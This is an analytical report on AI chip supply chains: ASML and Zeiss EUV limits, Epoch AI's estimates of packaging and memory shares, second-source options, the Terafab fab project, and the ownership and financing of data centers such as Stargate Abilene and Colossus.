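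Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML's planned output for 2027 and 2028 falls short of what customers want. Shilov's *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that some are already trying to order for 2030. A newcomer that ordered in late 2026 would therefore probably wait until 2029 or later, unless an existing customer gave up its place.

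By a rough estimate on Longport, an investor news feed, the chips for a one-gigawatt data center full of Rubin GPUs would take about 55,000 3-nanometer wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Printing them would occupy three and a half EUV machines, presumably for a year. At that rate, the 65 machines of 2026 could add at most about 19 gigawatts of AI chips a year, and only if none of them made phone or PC chips.

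ASML in turn buys all its lenses, mirrors and other critical optics from one company, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany, whose capacity limits how many lithography systems ASML can build. ASML warns that it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business if Zeiss ended the relationship or stopped production for long. Many other parts of an EUV machine also come from a single supplier, because a second one would be too expensive to maintain.

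A stoppage at Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines, would take a long time to affect an AI developer. Chipmakers would keep using the machines they have, and ASML's engineers would keep servicing them. The stoppage would mainly prevent new production lines from opening, so it would strongly limit the whole industry's growth but do little to stop a single company.

### How the supply divides among chip designers

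Epoch AI has estimated how much advanced logic, CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) went into accelerators designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It starts with the number of chips of each type sold each quarter, which it derives mostly from revenue. Because the parts are made before the chips are sold, it shifts processor wafers back by ten weeks and packaging and memory by eight. It then adds chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD had in stock, along with chips that US export controls left unsold.

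Next, Epoch AI works out the materials needed to make those chips. For packaging, it divides the number of chips by the number of working packages per wafer. Suppose a company makes a million accelerators, each wafer holds 16 packages and 95 percent of them work. The company would need 1,000,000 ÷ (16 × 0.95), or about 66,000 CoWoS wafers. Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC could package about 644,000 wafers in 2025, so the company would have used roughly 10 percent of the supply.

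| Designer | Share of CoWoS, 2025 | Share of HBM by value, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 58.5 percent | 69 percent |
| Google | 13 percent | 8 percent |
| AMD | 8.6 percent | 7 percent |
| Amazon | about 7 percent (by subtraction) | 6 percent |
| All four | 87 percent | 90 percent |

Nvidia used 7.4 percent of the advanced processor wafers, and AMD, Google and Amazon together used less than 3 percent. The rest of the supply went to other companies or went unused. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains that the data don't separately cover Microsoft, Meta or Tesla.

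TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and no company publishes the number of chips at each stage of production, so these shares are approximate. Epoch AI runs its model 10,000 times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs and reports the middle result. Outside estimates mostly agree. TrendForce attributes 68 percent of HBM to Nvidia, 10 percent to AMD, 9 percent to Google and 8 percent to Amazon. But JP Morgan puts Broadcom's use of CoWoS in 2025 at 96,000 wafers, while Epoch AI estimates 81,000 for Google. Chips that Broadcom makes for other customers may explain part of the gap.

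The agreement on packaging is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI takes its capacity figures partly from SemiWiki, a chip industry website, and then checks Google's share against SemiWiki's estimate. An error in SemiWiki's capacity figures could affect both estimates. Epoch AI's earlier *AI chip supply chain constraints* also put the four designers' share of CoWoS above 90 percent. Still, no plausible correction would change the order of the companies, because Nvidia uses more than four times as much CoWoS as Google.

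### A different place in the same queue

These figures partly support the claim that a custom design only moves a company to another place in the same queue. When Google makes more TPUs, it uses packaging and memory that could have gone into GPUs. The industry as a whole gets more chips only by using scarce parts more efficiently, and it still depends just as much on TSMC and the memory makers.

For an individual company, though, having its own allocation of packaging capacity is valuable. Google's designs used about 81,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, and Nvidia could not have redirected that capacity to another customer. A company that buys only GPUs, as xAI does, depends on how much capacity Nvidia gets and how Nvidia divides the finished chips among its customers.

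Custom chip designers haven't gained priority with suppliers. Google used about 59 percent more CoWoS in 2025 than in 2024, but Nvidia's use doubled, so Google's share fell from roughly 15 to 13 percent. In memory, Nvidia's share rose from 46 to 69 percent, while AMD, Google and Amazon together stayed near 21 percent. US export controls had largely closed the Chinese market to HBM at the end of 2024, and Nvidia took nearly all of the share lost by buyers outside these four companies. Nvidia could order early and in very large quantities, which seems to matter more to suppliers than who designed the chip.

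In *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, Yang (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging to grow in 2027, because AI agents need more of the processors that AMD sells.

A custom design can also reduce a company's need for a scarce part. For each CoWoS wafer, Nvidia's designs used nearly twice as much HBM by value as Google's. The real difference is probably smaller, because Epoch AI counts memory that Nvidia stockpiled and has no such data for Google. But if at least half of the difference is real, a memory shortage hurts Google less than it hurts Nvidia's customers.

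Dealing more directly with the factories would also make a developer with its own chip much easier to single out if TSMC wanted to cut it off, or a government told TSMC to. TSMC knows that a TPU is for Google, even when Broadcom places the order, whereas a GPU could end up with any of Nvidia's customers.

### The memory shortage of 2026

The four designers used 97 percent of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2025, and by May 2026 all three makers had effectively sold out. Major customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

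Microsoft and Meta both have custom chip programs, but these evidently didn't protect them from rising component prices. Epoch AI reported in May that higher prices accounted for about $25 billion of the $190 billion Microsoft planned in capital spending, and Meta raised its 2026 plans by $10 billion for the same reason. Those sums include components other than HBM, and neither company discloses HBM's share.

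Customers are more exposed to price increases from memory makers than to increases in TSMC's packaging prices. TSMC was reportedly considering a 20 percent increase in the price of CoWoS packaging (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, October 2026). Packaging was about 15 percent of an accelerator's component cost at the end of 2025, so that increase would add 3 percent to the cost. A 20 percent increase in HBM prices would add more than 12 percent.

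So far, the sellers' power has shown mainly in prices and delivery dates. As far as is publicly known, no memory maker has asked a developer to change how it builds or tests AI. But during a shortage, a supplier loses little by turning a customer away, because it can offer the same memory stacks to the next company in line.

### Attempts to add a second source

Chip designers have several ways to rely less on TSMC's Taiwanese plants. Each deals with one step and leaves others where they were.

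| Alternative | What it could replace | When | What still comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging at Intel | CoWoS | 2028 for Google's reported order | Processor dies from TSMC, HBM |
| Packaging at Amkor and other contractors | Part of TSMC's packaging work | Contractors were expanding in 2026 | Processor dies from TSMC, HBM |
| Wafers from Samsung or Intel | TSMC's wafers | About two years after a developer begins moving a design | HBM, EUV machines |
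| TSMC's plants in Arizona | TSMC's plants in Taiwan | Already producing, with more lines to come | HBM, some packaging in Taiwan |

#### Google's order and SK Hynix's tests at Intel

Intel's packaging method, EMIB, replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges, embedded in the substrate only where two dies need a fast connection. The bridges waste less silicon than a large interposer. Tom's Hardware reports that analysts at the research firm Bernstein put the cost of CoWoS for a chip like Rubin at $900 to $1,000 and expect EMIB to cost only a few hundred dollars. The analysts add that Intel has no production record with outside customers to confirm the EMIB estimate.

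Ordinary EMIB delivers power poorly to the most demanding accelerators, because the current has to travel around the bridges. A newer version, EMIB-T, sends power straight up through them. CoWoS is still better at connecting distant parts of a large package, because its interposer has finer wiring than a substrate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*. Neither method is clearly better overall, which suggests that Google is interested in EMIB at least partly because TSMC has too little CoWoS capacity.

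The Information, citing four people with knowledge of the matter, reports that Google has ordered packaging from Intel for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. That is large compared with Google's recent volume, which Epoch AI estimates at about 441,000 TPUs in the first quarter of 2026, or less than 1.8 million a year at that pace. If Intel delivers, TSMC will no longer be able to block those TPUs at packaging, but it could still block them by withholding the dies. Dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea would also have to travel to Intel's plants.

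Intel may not deliver on time. As of June 2026, no named outside customer had AI chips in volume production with EMIB, although Intel uses the method in its own server processors. SK Hynix is testing whether its HBM works reliably in Intel's packages. A poor result would be a serious setback, because customers who need millions of stacks have little use for a package that doesn't work with the leading maker's memory. A good result could also attract Nvidia, which is considering Intel for a processor due in 2028. Google would then compete with Nvidia for space at Intel as well.

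Until Intel is ready, other contractors can do some of the work. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and cloud companies are turning to Amkor, an American packaging company, and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry.

#### Wafers from Samsung and Intel

Replacing TSMC's wafers is harder than replacing its packaging. Each foundry has its own rules for laying out a chip, so switching foundries requires a new layout, tape-out and testing, just as changing design partners does. A developer with finished RTL could save some of the 22 months that OpenAI allowed for Jalapeño, but would probably lose that time learning an unfamiliar process.

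Samsung and Intel together have perhaps 5 to 15 percent of global chipmaking capacity at 5 nanometers and below. Accelerators from the four designers used about 10 percent of that global capacity in 2025, so the two companies could in theory have made a large part of them. But they already use many of these lines for other products, and AI demand has grown greatly since then.

Samsung's contract for Tesla's AI6 shows that a large customer will trust it with an important AI chip. Intel has no large outside customer for its foundry business, though its partnership in Terafab might bring one. The foundry business lost $10.3 billion in 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 outside customers provided $174 million of its $5.4 billion in revenue. Intel makes its own processors with its newest process, 18A, and reports that the share of usable chips is rising by 7 to 8 percent a month. A developer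 that needed wafers in 2027 could not count on Samsung or Intel for nearly as many as TSMC supplies.

#### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's Arizona plants would help customers get wafers if an earthquake or a blockade cut off Taiwan, but they wouldn't help a customer that TSMC itself refused to serve. Some of the Arizona wafers still go to Taiwan for packaging, according to AsiaAI.FYI, so a blockade would hold up those chips too. If TSMC or a contractor packaged them in the United States, they would no longer need that trip, but the HBM would still have to come from abroad, mostly from South Korea.

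New plants in Arizona, Texas or anywhere else also need EUV machines. Samsung, Intel, TSMC and the memory makers all buy theirs from ASML, so until ASML and Zeiss can build more, each machine that goes to a second source leaves one fewer for TSMC and the memory makers.

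## Building a chip factory: the Terafab project

Most AI developers leave manufacturing to the foundries. OpenAI considered building its own network of foundries, but Reuters reported in October 2024 that it had dropped the idea because of the cost and time involved. Among the owners of leading AI developers, only SpaceX, which owns xAI, is trying to build a chip factory, or fab. It is planning Terafab with Tesla. If Terafab succeeds, SpaceX will control chip manufacturing, a step for which xAI's rivals depend on TSMC.

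### Two sites in Texas

Musk announced Terafab in March 2026, arguing that his companies would otherwise go without the chips they needed. Fortune (2026) reported that he would start with a smaller "advanced technology fab" in Austin, with the equipment to make and test any kind of chip. Tesla broke ground in April on a research fab at its Austin car factory, according to Manufacturing Today's *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab*. Intel joined the project the same month.

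The main campus is in Grimes County, about an hour northwest of Houston. SpaceX and Tesla presented a plan on August 6 to spend $16.8 billion on a first phase and eventually reach 100 million square feet of floor space. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* reports that the first phase will probably use 14A, the process Intel is developing to follow 18A. SpaceX's *Project Description*, filed with the state of Texas, describes up to four phases for $55 billion to $119 billion. Each phase would be a working factory, and SpaceX would decide after finishing one whether to build the next.

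Little of the campus exists yet. KTRH's *Elon Musk Breaks Ground on Massive Semiconductor Plant Northwest of Houston* (2026) dates the ground-breaking to August, but *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reported it in December, when SpaceX had just filed for permits. The August event may have been a ceremony. Planned spending is also low at first. The site lies in two school districts, and TeraFab AI's *Description of Eligible Property* budgets $123 million in 2026, $3.7 billion in 2027 and $6.5 billion in 2028 for the larger share of phase one. The 2026 amount is less than the price of one standard EUV machine, which is roughly $200 million.

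It is unclear how much equipment the companies have ordered. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026) reported in early October that they had begun ordering from the toolmakers ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. According to Cherney's *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* (2026), when an analyst asked Musk on October 20 whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, he thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries but did not answer directly.

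SpaceX and Tesla will have to find most of the money themselves. Texas has offered a $30 million grant (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*, 2026). SpaceX also asked for relief from school taxes and told the state that without it the project would probably leave Texas. Both school districts agreed to the relief, Manufacturing Dive reports. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter skeptical of SpaceX's plans, puts the relief at about $1.66 billion through 2046 if SpaceX builds all four phases.

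SpaceX and Tesla should be able to afford the $16.8 billion first phase. They were together worth more than $3 trillion in August, according to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026), so it would cost about half a percent of their combined value. Later phases would compete for funding with SpaceX's other projects, which cost $430 billion in total by Cape Fear Advisors' count.

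Jon Peddie Research described the schedule as it stood in August, but Musk gave new dates on the October call.

| Milestone | August schedule | October schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First output in Austin | Small batches of Tesla's AI5 chip, late 2026 or early 2027 | A test chip, about May or June 2027 |
| First chips from Grimes County | Tesla's AI6 and SpaceX's D3, late 2027 | No date reported |
| Volume production | 2028 | Third or fourth quarter of 2028 |

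The test chip will contain SRAM, a simple memory circuit that repeats the same pattern many times, which makes manufacturing faults easy to locate. Such a chip is a normal first step for a new fab, well before a product like AI5. In June SpaceX told Texas that prototype fabrication was already under way, which is hard to reconcile with a first working test chip a year later.

### Intel's license and TSMC's condition

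A manufacturing process is a recipe of many hundreds of steps, with settings for each machine and rules that chip designers must follow. A newcomer would need many years to develop one. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has confirmed that Terafab will license the company's 14A process and that Musk's team will build and run the plant, HardverFokusz.hu reports. The companies have not published any terms. SpaceX's prospectus mentioned only a "general framework" with Tesla and Intel and left the details to later agreements, according to a press report quoted in the Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026). In late October, Cherney could find no public account of how the collaboration would work.

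The license would save Terafab years of research, but Intel has not yet used 14A for volume production. Terafab's engineers would be learning the process while Intel's were still correcting it. Terafab would also depend on Intel for those corrections and for whatever process comes after 14A. The license terms are unpublished, so it is not publicly known whether Intel could withdraw the license in a dispute.

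TSMC has also talked to Terafab. *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC confirmed the discussions in October but insisted on controlling any fab it took part in. Musk later said that Terafab would run the plant itself. A plant managed by TSMC would probably produce good chips sooner, because TSMC has opened many fabs and SpaceX has opened none. But TSMC could then refuse to make xAI's chips in Texas, just as it can in Taiwan. Keeping control gives Musk more independence but also a greater risk of failure.

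### What one site would remove from the chain

Terafab would make, package and test processors and memory on one campus, instead of leaving each step to a different company. SpaceX also plans to make its own photomasks there.

Making masks, wafers and packages on one site should shorten the time between finding a fault and testing the correction. Engineers could order new masks from the next building, and finished dies wouldn't have to wait for a flight or for a place on another company's packaging line. The wafers would still take months, because the processing steps take up most of that time.

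Terafab would also replace foundries, packaging companies and memory makers, all of which can currently delay a chip designer. Replacing the memory makers would be worth the most, since memory is the largest part of an accelerator's component cost, but it may also be the hardest. 14A is a process for making processors, and none of Intel, SpaceX and Tesla makes HBM. Unless Terafab finds a partner with a memory process, its processors will have to wait for memory from the existing makers.

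The first chips are also not meant for Colossus. Tom's Hardware describes inference processors for Tesla's robots and driverless cars, and more powerful ones for data centers in orbit. Supply Chain Dive reports that about 20 percent of the output is for use on Earth. xAI could ask for a different mix, but it would need a chip designed for training, and neither SpaceX nor Tesla has announced one.

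### What Terafab would still need

- **Machines.** Intel plans to use ASML's high-NA EUV machines for 14A. Other toolmakers supply the equipment that etches, coats and inspects wafers. All of it needs spare parts and regular service.
- **Photomask supplies.** A company that makes its own masks still has to buy the machines that write them and nearly flawless blank plates to write on.
- **Wafers, gases and chemicals.** A fab uses these every day. They include blank silicon wafers, very pure gases and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern.
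- **Trained staff.** Terafab has hired Gary Jiang, who spent 18 years at Intel running fabs in Arizona, according to Zafar (2026), in *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager*. The first phase is supposed to employ 3,000 people.

Owning a fab therefore changes which suppliers have leverage over an AI developer. A data center can keep running on the chips it has installed, but a fab that receives no photoresist stops when its stock runs out, and some photoresists keep for only a few months. If suppliers refused to serve Terafab, production of new chips would stop while Colossus kept running. A refusal by TSMC would have much the same effect, but with Terafab, many more companies could refuse.

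### A terawatt in wafers and dollars

Terafab is named for its goal of making a terawatt of compute a year, or chips that together draw 1,000 gigawatts. That is about twice the average electricity consumption of the United States and a thousand times the power of Colossus.

TSMC's Arizona plants give an idea of the cost. In December 2022 TSMC announced that the first two would cost about $40 billion and make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or roughly $67,000 per wafer of yearly capacity. By the rough Longport estimate, a gigawatt of Rubin GPUs takes 55,000 processor wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Enough capacity to make the processors for one gigawatt of GPUs a year would then cost about $3.7 billion (55,000 × $67,000). Assuming memory capacity costs half as much per wafer, the memory would add $5.7 billion, for a total of $9.3 billion.

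| Investment | Yearly output, processors only | Yearly output, with matching memory |
|---|---|---|
| $16.8 billion (first phase) | 4.6 gigawatts | 1.8 gigawatts |
| $55 billion (four phases, low estimate) | 15 gigawatts | 6 gigawatts |
| $119 billion (four phases, high estimate) | 32 gigawatts | 13 gigawatts |

The first phase would supply less than half a percent of a terawatt. Meeting the full goal would cost $3.7 trillion for processors alone and $9.3 trillion with memory. It would also require about 3,500 EUV machines, more than fifty times as many as ASML plans to make in 2026.

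These figures probably overstate Terafab's output. Equipment for 14A costs more than equipment for the older processes in Arizona, and the calculation leaves out packaging. TeraFab AI also lists gas turbines, GPUs and other AI accelerators among the things it intends to buy, so part of the $16.8 billion will not go into chipmaking. Chips that draw more power per square centimeter would need fewer wafers per gigawatt, but even a tenfold reduction would leave the first phase below 5 percent of the goal.

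The factory could still matter if it fell far short of a terawatt. An output of 1.8 gigawatts a year would be enough for nearly two more sites the size of Colossus annually. A developer with that supply could keep growing even if every foundry refused to deal with it, provided the chips suited its work.

### Whether it can open in 2028

Musk's target allows 19 to 24 months between December 2026 and volume production. TSMC took about three and a half years at its first Arizona fab, from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in late 2024. Supply Chain Dive reports that TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab well before the planned start of volume production in the second half of 2027. Installing machines and tuning the process take up the time in between, and faster construction can't shorten it much.

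Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is a closer comparison because it is also a newcomer using another company's technology, in this case IBM's. With strong government support, it broke ground in September 2023, showed working transistors in July 2025 and aimed for volume production in 2027, about four years after breaking ground.

Supporters can point out that Terafab's customers are its owners. Many companies delay building a fab when they are unsure who will buy the chips, but SpaceX and Tesla can keep spending through a bad first year because they want the chips themselves. Musk's companies also build quickly, as the first Colossus cluster showed. Licensing has worked before, too. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, licensed a process from Samsung in 2014 and put it into production, although it already had experienced staff and a running fab.

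The Colossus comparison is weak because xAI filled that building with finished machines from companies that knew how to make them. Terafab's hardest task is to raise its yield, the share of dies that work. A common approximation is

yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the area of the die in square centimeters and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter. Take a large accelerator die of 8 square centimeters. In a mature fab with 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 45 percent of the dies work. In a new fab with 0.5, only 2 percent do, and each working die costs more than twenty times as much. A die of 1 square centimeter would still yield 61 percent in the new fab. Designers can rescue some large dies by switching off faulty sections, but a new fab can usually make small chips long before it can make big ones cheaply.

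Engineers reduce defects by running wafers, finding what went wrong and trying again. If each wafer takes three to four months to process, Terafab has time for only four or five full rounds between its first test chip and the end of 2028. Terafab can run experiments in parallel, and Intel will share some of what it learns. But the Austin team must also transfer the process to Grimes County in the same period.

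The other difficulty is getting tools in time. At 1.8 gigawatts a year, the first phase would need about six EUV machines, and a new customer would normally wait until 2029 or later for them. ASML may deliver early, as Musk suggested, or Intel could give up some of its places in the queue. TeraFab AI's budget still puts 63 percent of its spending in 2028, so much of the equipment would arrive in the year Musk wants the plant to reach volume production.

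Musk put "big error bars" on the timeline and called volume production in late 2028 a possible outcome. Cherney notes that Musk's companies have often missed the dates he set, and Fortune notes that he has no background in making chips. If Terafab took as long as TSMC's first Arizona fab, it would reach volume production in mid-2030. That seems more likely than 2028, but a new company would have to match the most experienced foundry in the world to meet even that date.

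In October, SpaceX raised its target to at least 13 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027, Cape Fear Advisors reports. Even if Terafab keeps to Musk's schedule, it will supply none of the chips for that target, so SpaceX will have to buy them from Nvidia or another outside supplier.

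## Who owns the data centers and the chips inside them

If Nvidia refuses to sell to a developer that owns its chips, the developer loses only future deliveries. A developer that rents can also lose the chips it is already using, because a cloud company can close its account in minutes.

### Owners and renters

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) still attributed nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity to cloud partners.

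The table gives the middle estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for how much each developer used.

| Developer | Computing power used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
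| xAI | 0.62 million | xAI |

The estimate of OpenAI's chip count is fairly reliable because two methods gave nearly the same answer. Epoch AI took the 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity that OpenAI disclosed and converted it to chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation started from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which was $16.3 billion in 2025. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, could have had between 1 million and 2.5 million chips. The range is wide because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between the lab and the rest of the company.

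Both renters have taken steps toward more control. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. In August OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). A direct lease could remove the cloud company that usually stands between OpenAI and its landlord, but the landlord would still own the campus.

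### The owners of Stargate's Abilene site

Stargate is a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build data centers for OpenAI. OpenAI will not own the hardware at any of the seven US sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists Oracle as the hardware owner at five and SoftBank at two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, were running by November 1, 2026, with chips equivalent to about a million H100s. OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model there, according to Oracle.

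| Part of the site | Owner | What the owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Land and substations | Lancium | Disconnect the site from the grid |
| Buildings | Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, jointly | Evict Oracle if it broke its lease |
| Debt on the buildings | Mostly JPMorgan | Take over the buildings if their owners defaulted |
| Chips | Oracle | Close OpenAI's access |
| On-site gas plant | A campus association | Cut off up to 30 percent of the site's power |

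According to *Lancium*, an entry in the industry directory Baxtel, the Blackstone-backed developer Lancium owns the land and the electrical equipment and leases the land to Crusoe, which built the data center. Crusoe owns the buildings through a $15 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure (Crusoe, 2025).

Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake* quotes press reports on the site's finances. JPMorgan provided $9.6 billion in loans, and Crusoe and Blue Owl put in about $5 billion in cash. Oracle took a 15-year lease and planned to spend about $40 billion on Nvidia chips. The chips may have cost less, since Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the entire site at $31.2 billion.

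Oracle appears to be the only tenant of the campus. *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), published by Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that handled the deal, describes the campus as fully leased to one Fortune 100 company, which fits Oracle but not OpenAI. PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026) names both companies as tenants, perhaps because OpenAI uses the site. If the law firm is right, OpenAI has a contract for computing power but no lease on the buildings.

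The 360-megawatt gas plant belongs to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station*. The name suggests that the campus's owners run the association together. The site can also draw power from the Texas grid.

Oracle could cut off OpenAI fastest, because it could close OpenAI's access without shutting down any machines. The two companies haven't published the terms on which Oracle could do this. The owners of the buildings could evict Oracle for breaking its lease, which would also cost OpenAI its computing power, but eviction would normally take a court case. JPMorgan has little reason to empty the buildings, because the rent repays its loans. If an owner defaulted, JPMorgan would probably replace the owner and keep Oracle as the tenant.

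### Colossus and Google's own sites

xAI nearly became a tenant in Abilene. Siegler recounts that it had planned to use the site through Oracle, lost patience with the pace of construction and built Colossus instead. Abilene's first building took almost 16 months from land clearing to full operation, about four times as long as the first Colossus cluster needed in its existing factory shell. No cloud company can now close xAI's account at Colossus.

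xAI's finances are less independent. Epoch AI notes that other parties jointly own some of its data centers. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a SpaceX lease for up to $51.3 billion of GPUs, in which investors own the chips and SpaceX pays to use them. If SpaceX stopped paying, the investors could claim the chips, but they would probably need a court order and would have to get into a building that SpaceX controls. Oracle could act much faster if OpenAI stopped paying.

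At its own sites, Google owns the buildings and the chips and runs the software that controls access to them. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, that half served its cloud business, and that Google's own AI models used about 35 percent of that half. The remaining 65 percent comes to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Anthropic used in total. If new deliveries stopped, Google could let its customers' contracts run out and give those chips to Gemini, a reserve that OpenAI and Anthropic don't have.

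### How landlords and lenders gain leverage

A lease protects a tenant who keeps to its terms. The landlord has the most leverage when the lease ends or when the tenant wants more space.

Lenders have the most leverage before construction, when they can refuse a loan or make it expensive. Cape Fear Advisors found that the interest rate on AI hardware debt in 2026 depended on who backed it. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, paid 7 percent on a loan supported by a contract with Meta. SpaceX paid 8.28 percent on its own credit. Fermi, a young company developing a power and data center campus in Texas, paid 12.3 to 16.9 percent. Borrowing $1 billion at 16.9 percent instead of 7 percent adds $99 million a year in interest, which could make a project unprofitable.

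After construction, lenders rely on their claims to the property. PFI gives the example of a $3 billion data center in North Dakota that an Oracle subsidiary leases for 15 years. Bondholders have first claim on nearly all the project's assets, contracts and income. A reserve account also holds enough to cover six months of debt payments if Oracle stopped paying rent.

Prepayments also shift leverage from the developer to the cloud company. Suppose a developer pays $2 billion in advance for capacity that a cloud company will deliver in two years. The payment may secure a place at the front of the queue. But if the cloud company later demands a higher price, the developer can't easily walk away, because it would have to recover its $2 billion first. If the cloud company went bankrupt, the developer might be repaid only from whatever was left after the secured lenders.

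So far, financiers who held back have affected who builds data centers and where more than how much capacity OpenAI can use. Blue Owl put no equity into Oracle's Michigan site, and Oracle's share price fell on the news, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025). Workers were nevertheless laying the site's foundations by March 2026. That month, PFI reported that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped plans to expand in Abilene after negotiations over financing and changes in OpenAI's needs. OpenAI decided to put the capacity elsewhere.

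Chip suppliers may also become financial backers. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) describes a possible arrangement in which Nvidia would guarantee the debt. OpenAI would then depend on Nvidia's credit as well as its chips, and replacing the GPUs with Jalapeño would end only its dependence on the chips.

### When one tenant provides most of the income

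Oracle would put its own income at risk if it threatened OpenAI, its largest tenant. Scott (2026) reports in *Foreign Policy Journal* that OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion over five years. Dubitsky (2026) calculates in *AI Patient Zero* that OpenAI accounts for about 45 percent of the $664 billion that customers have committed to pay Oracle. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build what OpenAI ordered, and it needs OpenAI's payments to cover its rent and debts.

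The lengths of the contracts also favor OpenAI. If Oracle's 15-year lease in Abilene and OpenAI's five-year contract began on the same day, Oracle would owe rent for ten years after OpenAI was free to leave. CoreWeave has a similar problem with a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If CoreWeave repaid the loan in equal yearly amounts, it would still owe about $1 billion when the average contract ended. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 65 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026.

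Dubitsky, a longtime critic of Oracle's finances, thinks Oracle could default on its debts. The rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating in July to one step above junk, and a loan for its New Mexico site reportedly traded at 90 cents on the dollar. According to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026), Oracle responded to such doubts in November, after raising $20 billion, by saying it had all the money it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract. Even if that is true, Oracle still has to repay the money, so it has a strong reason not to cut off OpenAI in an ordinary dispute.

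A big tenant's leverage depends on how quickly its landlord could replace it. In 2026, landlords could often do so easily. Microsoft took over the Abilene expansion within weeks, and Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* notes that Nvidia and Meta had also shown interest. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30 percent in the first months of the year. A cloud company that lost OpenAI in such a market could probably rent out its chips again, though finding customers for $300 billion of capacity would take much longer than filling one building.

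AI developers may gain bargaining power over the cloud companies they rent from. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that their share would double in about two and a half years if it started at 20 percent and their capacity grew a third faster than the world's. Cloud companies would then have few other customers large enough to replace them. But that wouldn't protect a developer from a government order, which a cloud company would have to obey whatever it cost.

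### Renting a rival's chips

Anthropic now depends on Amazon and Google, which designed their own chips partly to depend less on Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, measured by electrical power. One Amazon campus in Indiana, part of Project Rainier, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 40 percent of Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic also rents Google TPUs and Nvidia GPUs.

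A developer that rents Nvidia GPUs can move its programs to any cloud company with room for them. Anthropic can't do this with programs written for Trainium, which only Amazon offers, and it has few other places to run software written for TPUs. Leaving Amazon or Google would mean rewriting kernels as well as finding new capacity. Google also competes with Anthropic through Gemini, and the large cloud companies sell access to Claude on their own platforms. Those sales brought in about 20 to 25 percent of Anthropic's revenue from running its models in 2025. Anthropic could therefore lose customers as well as chips in a dispute with a cloud company.

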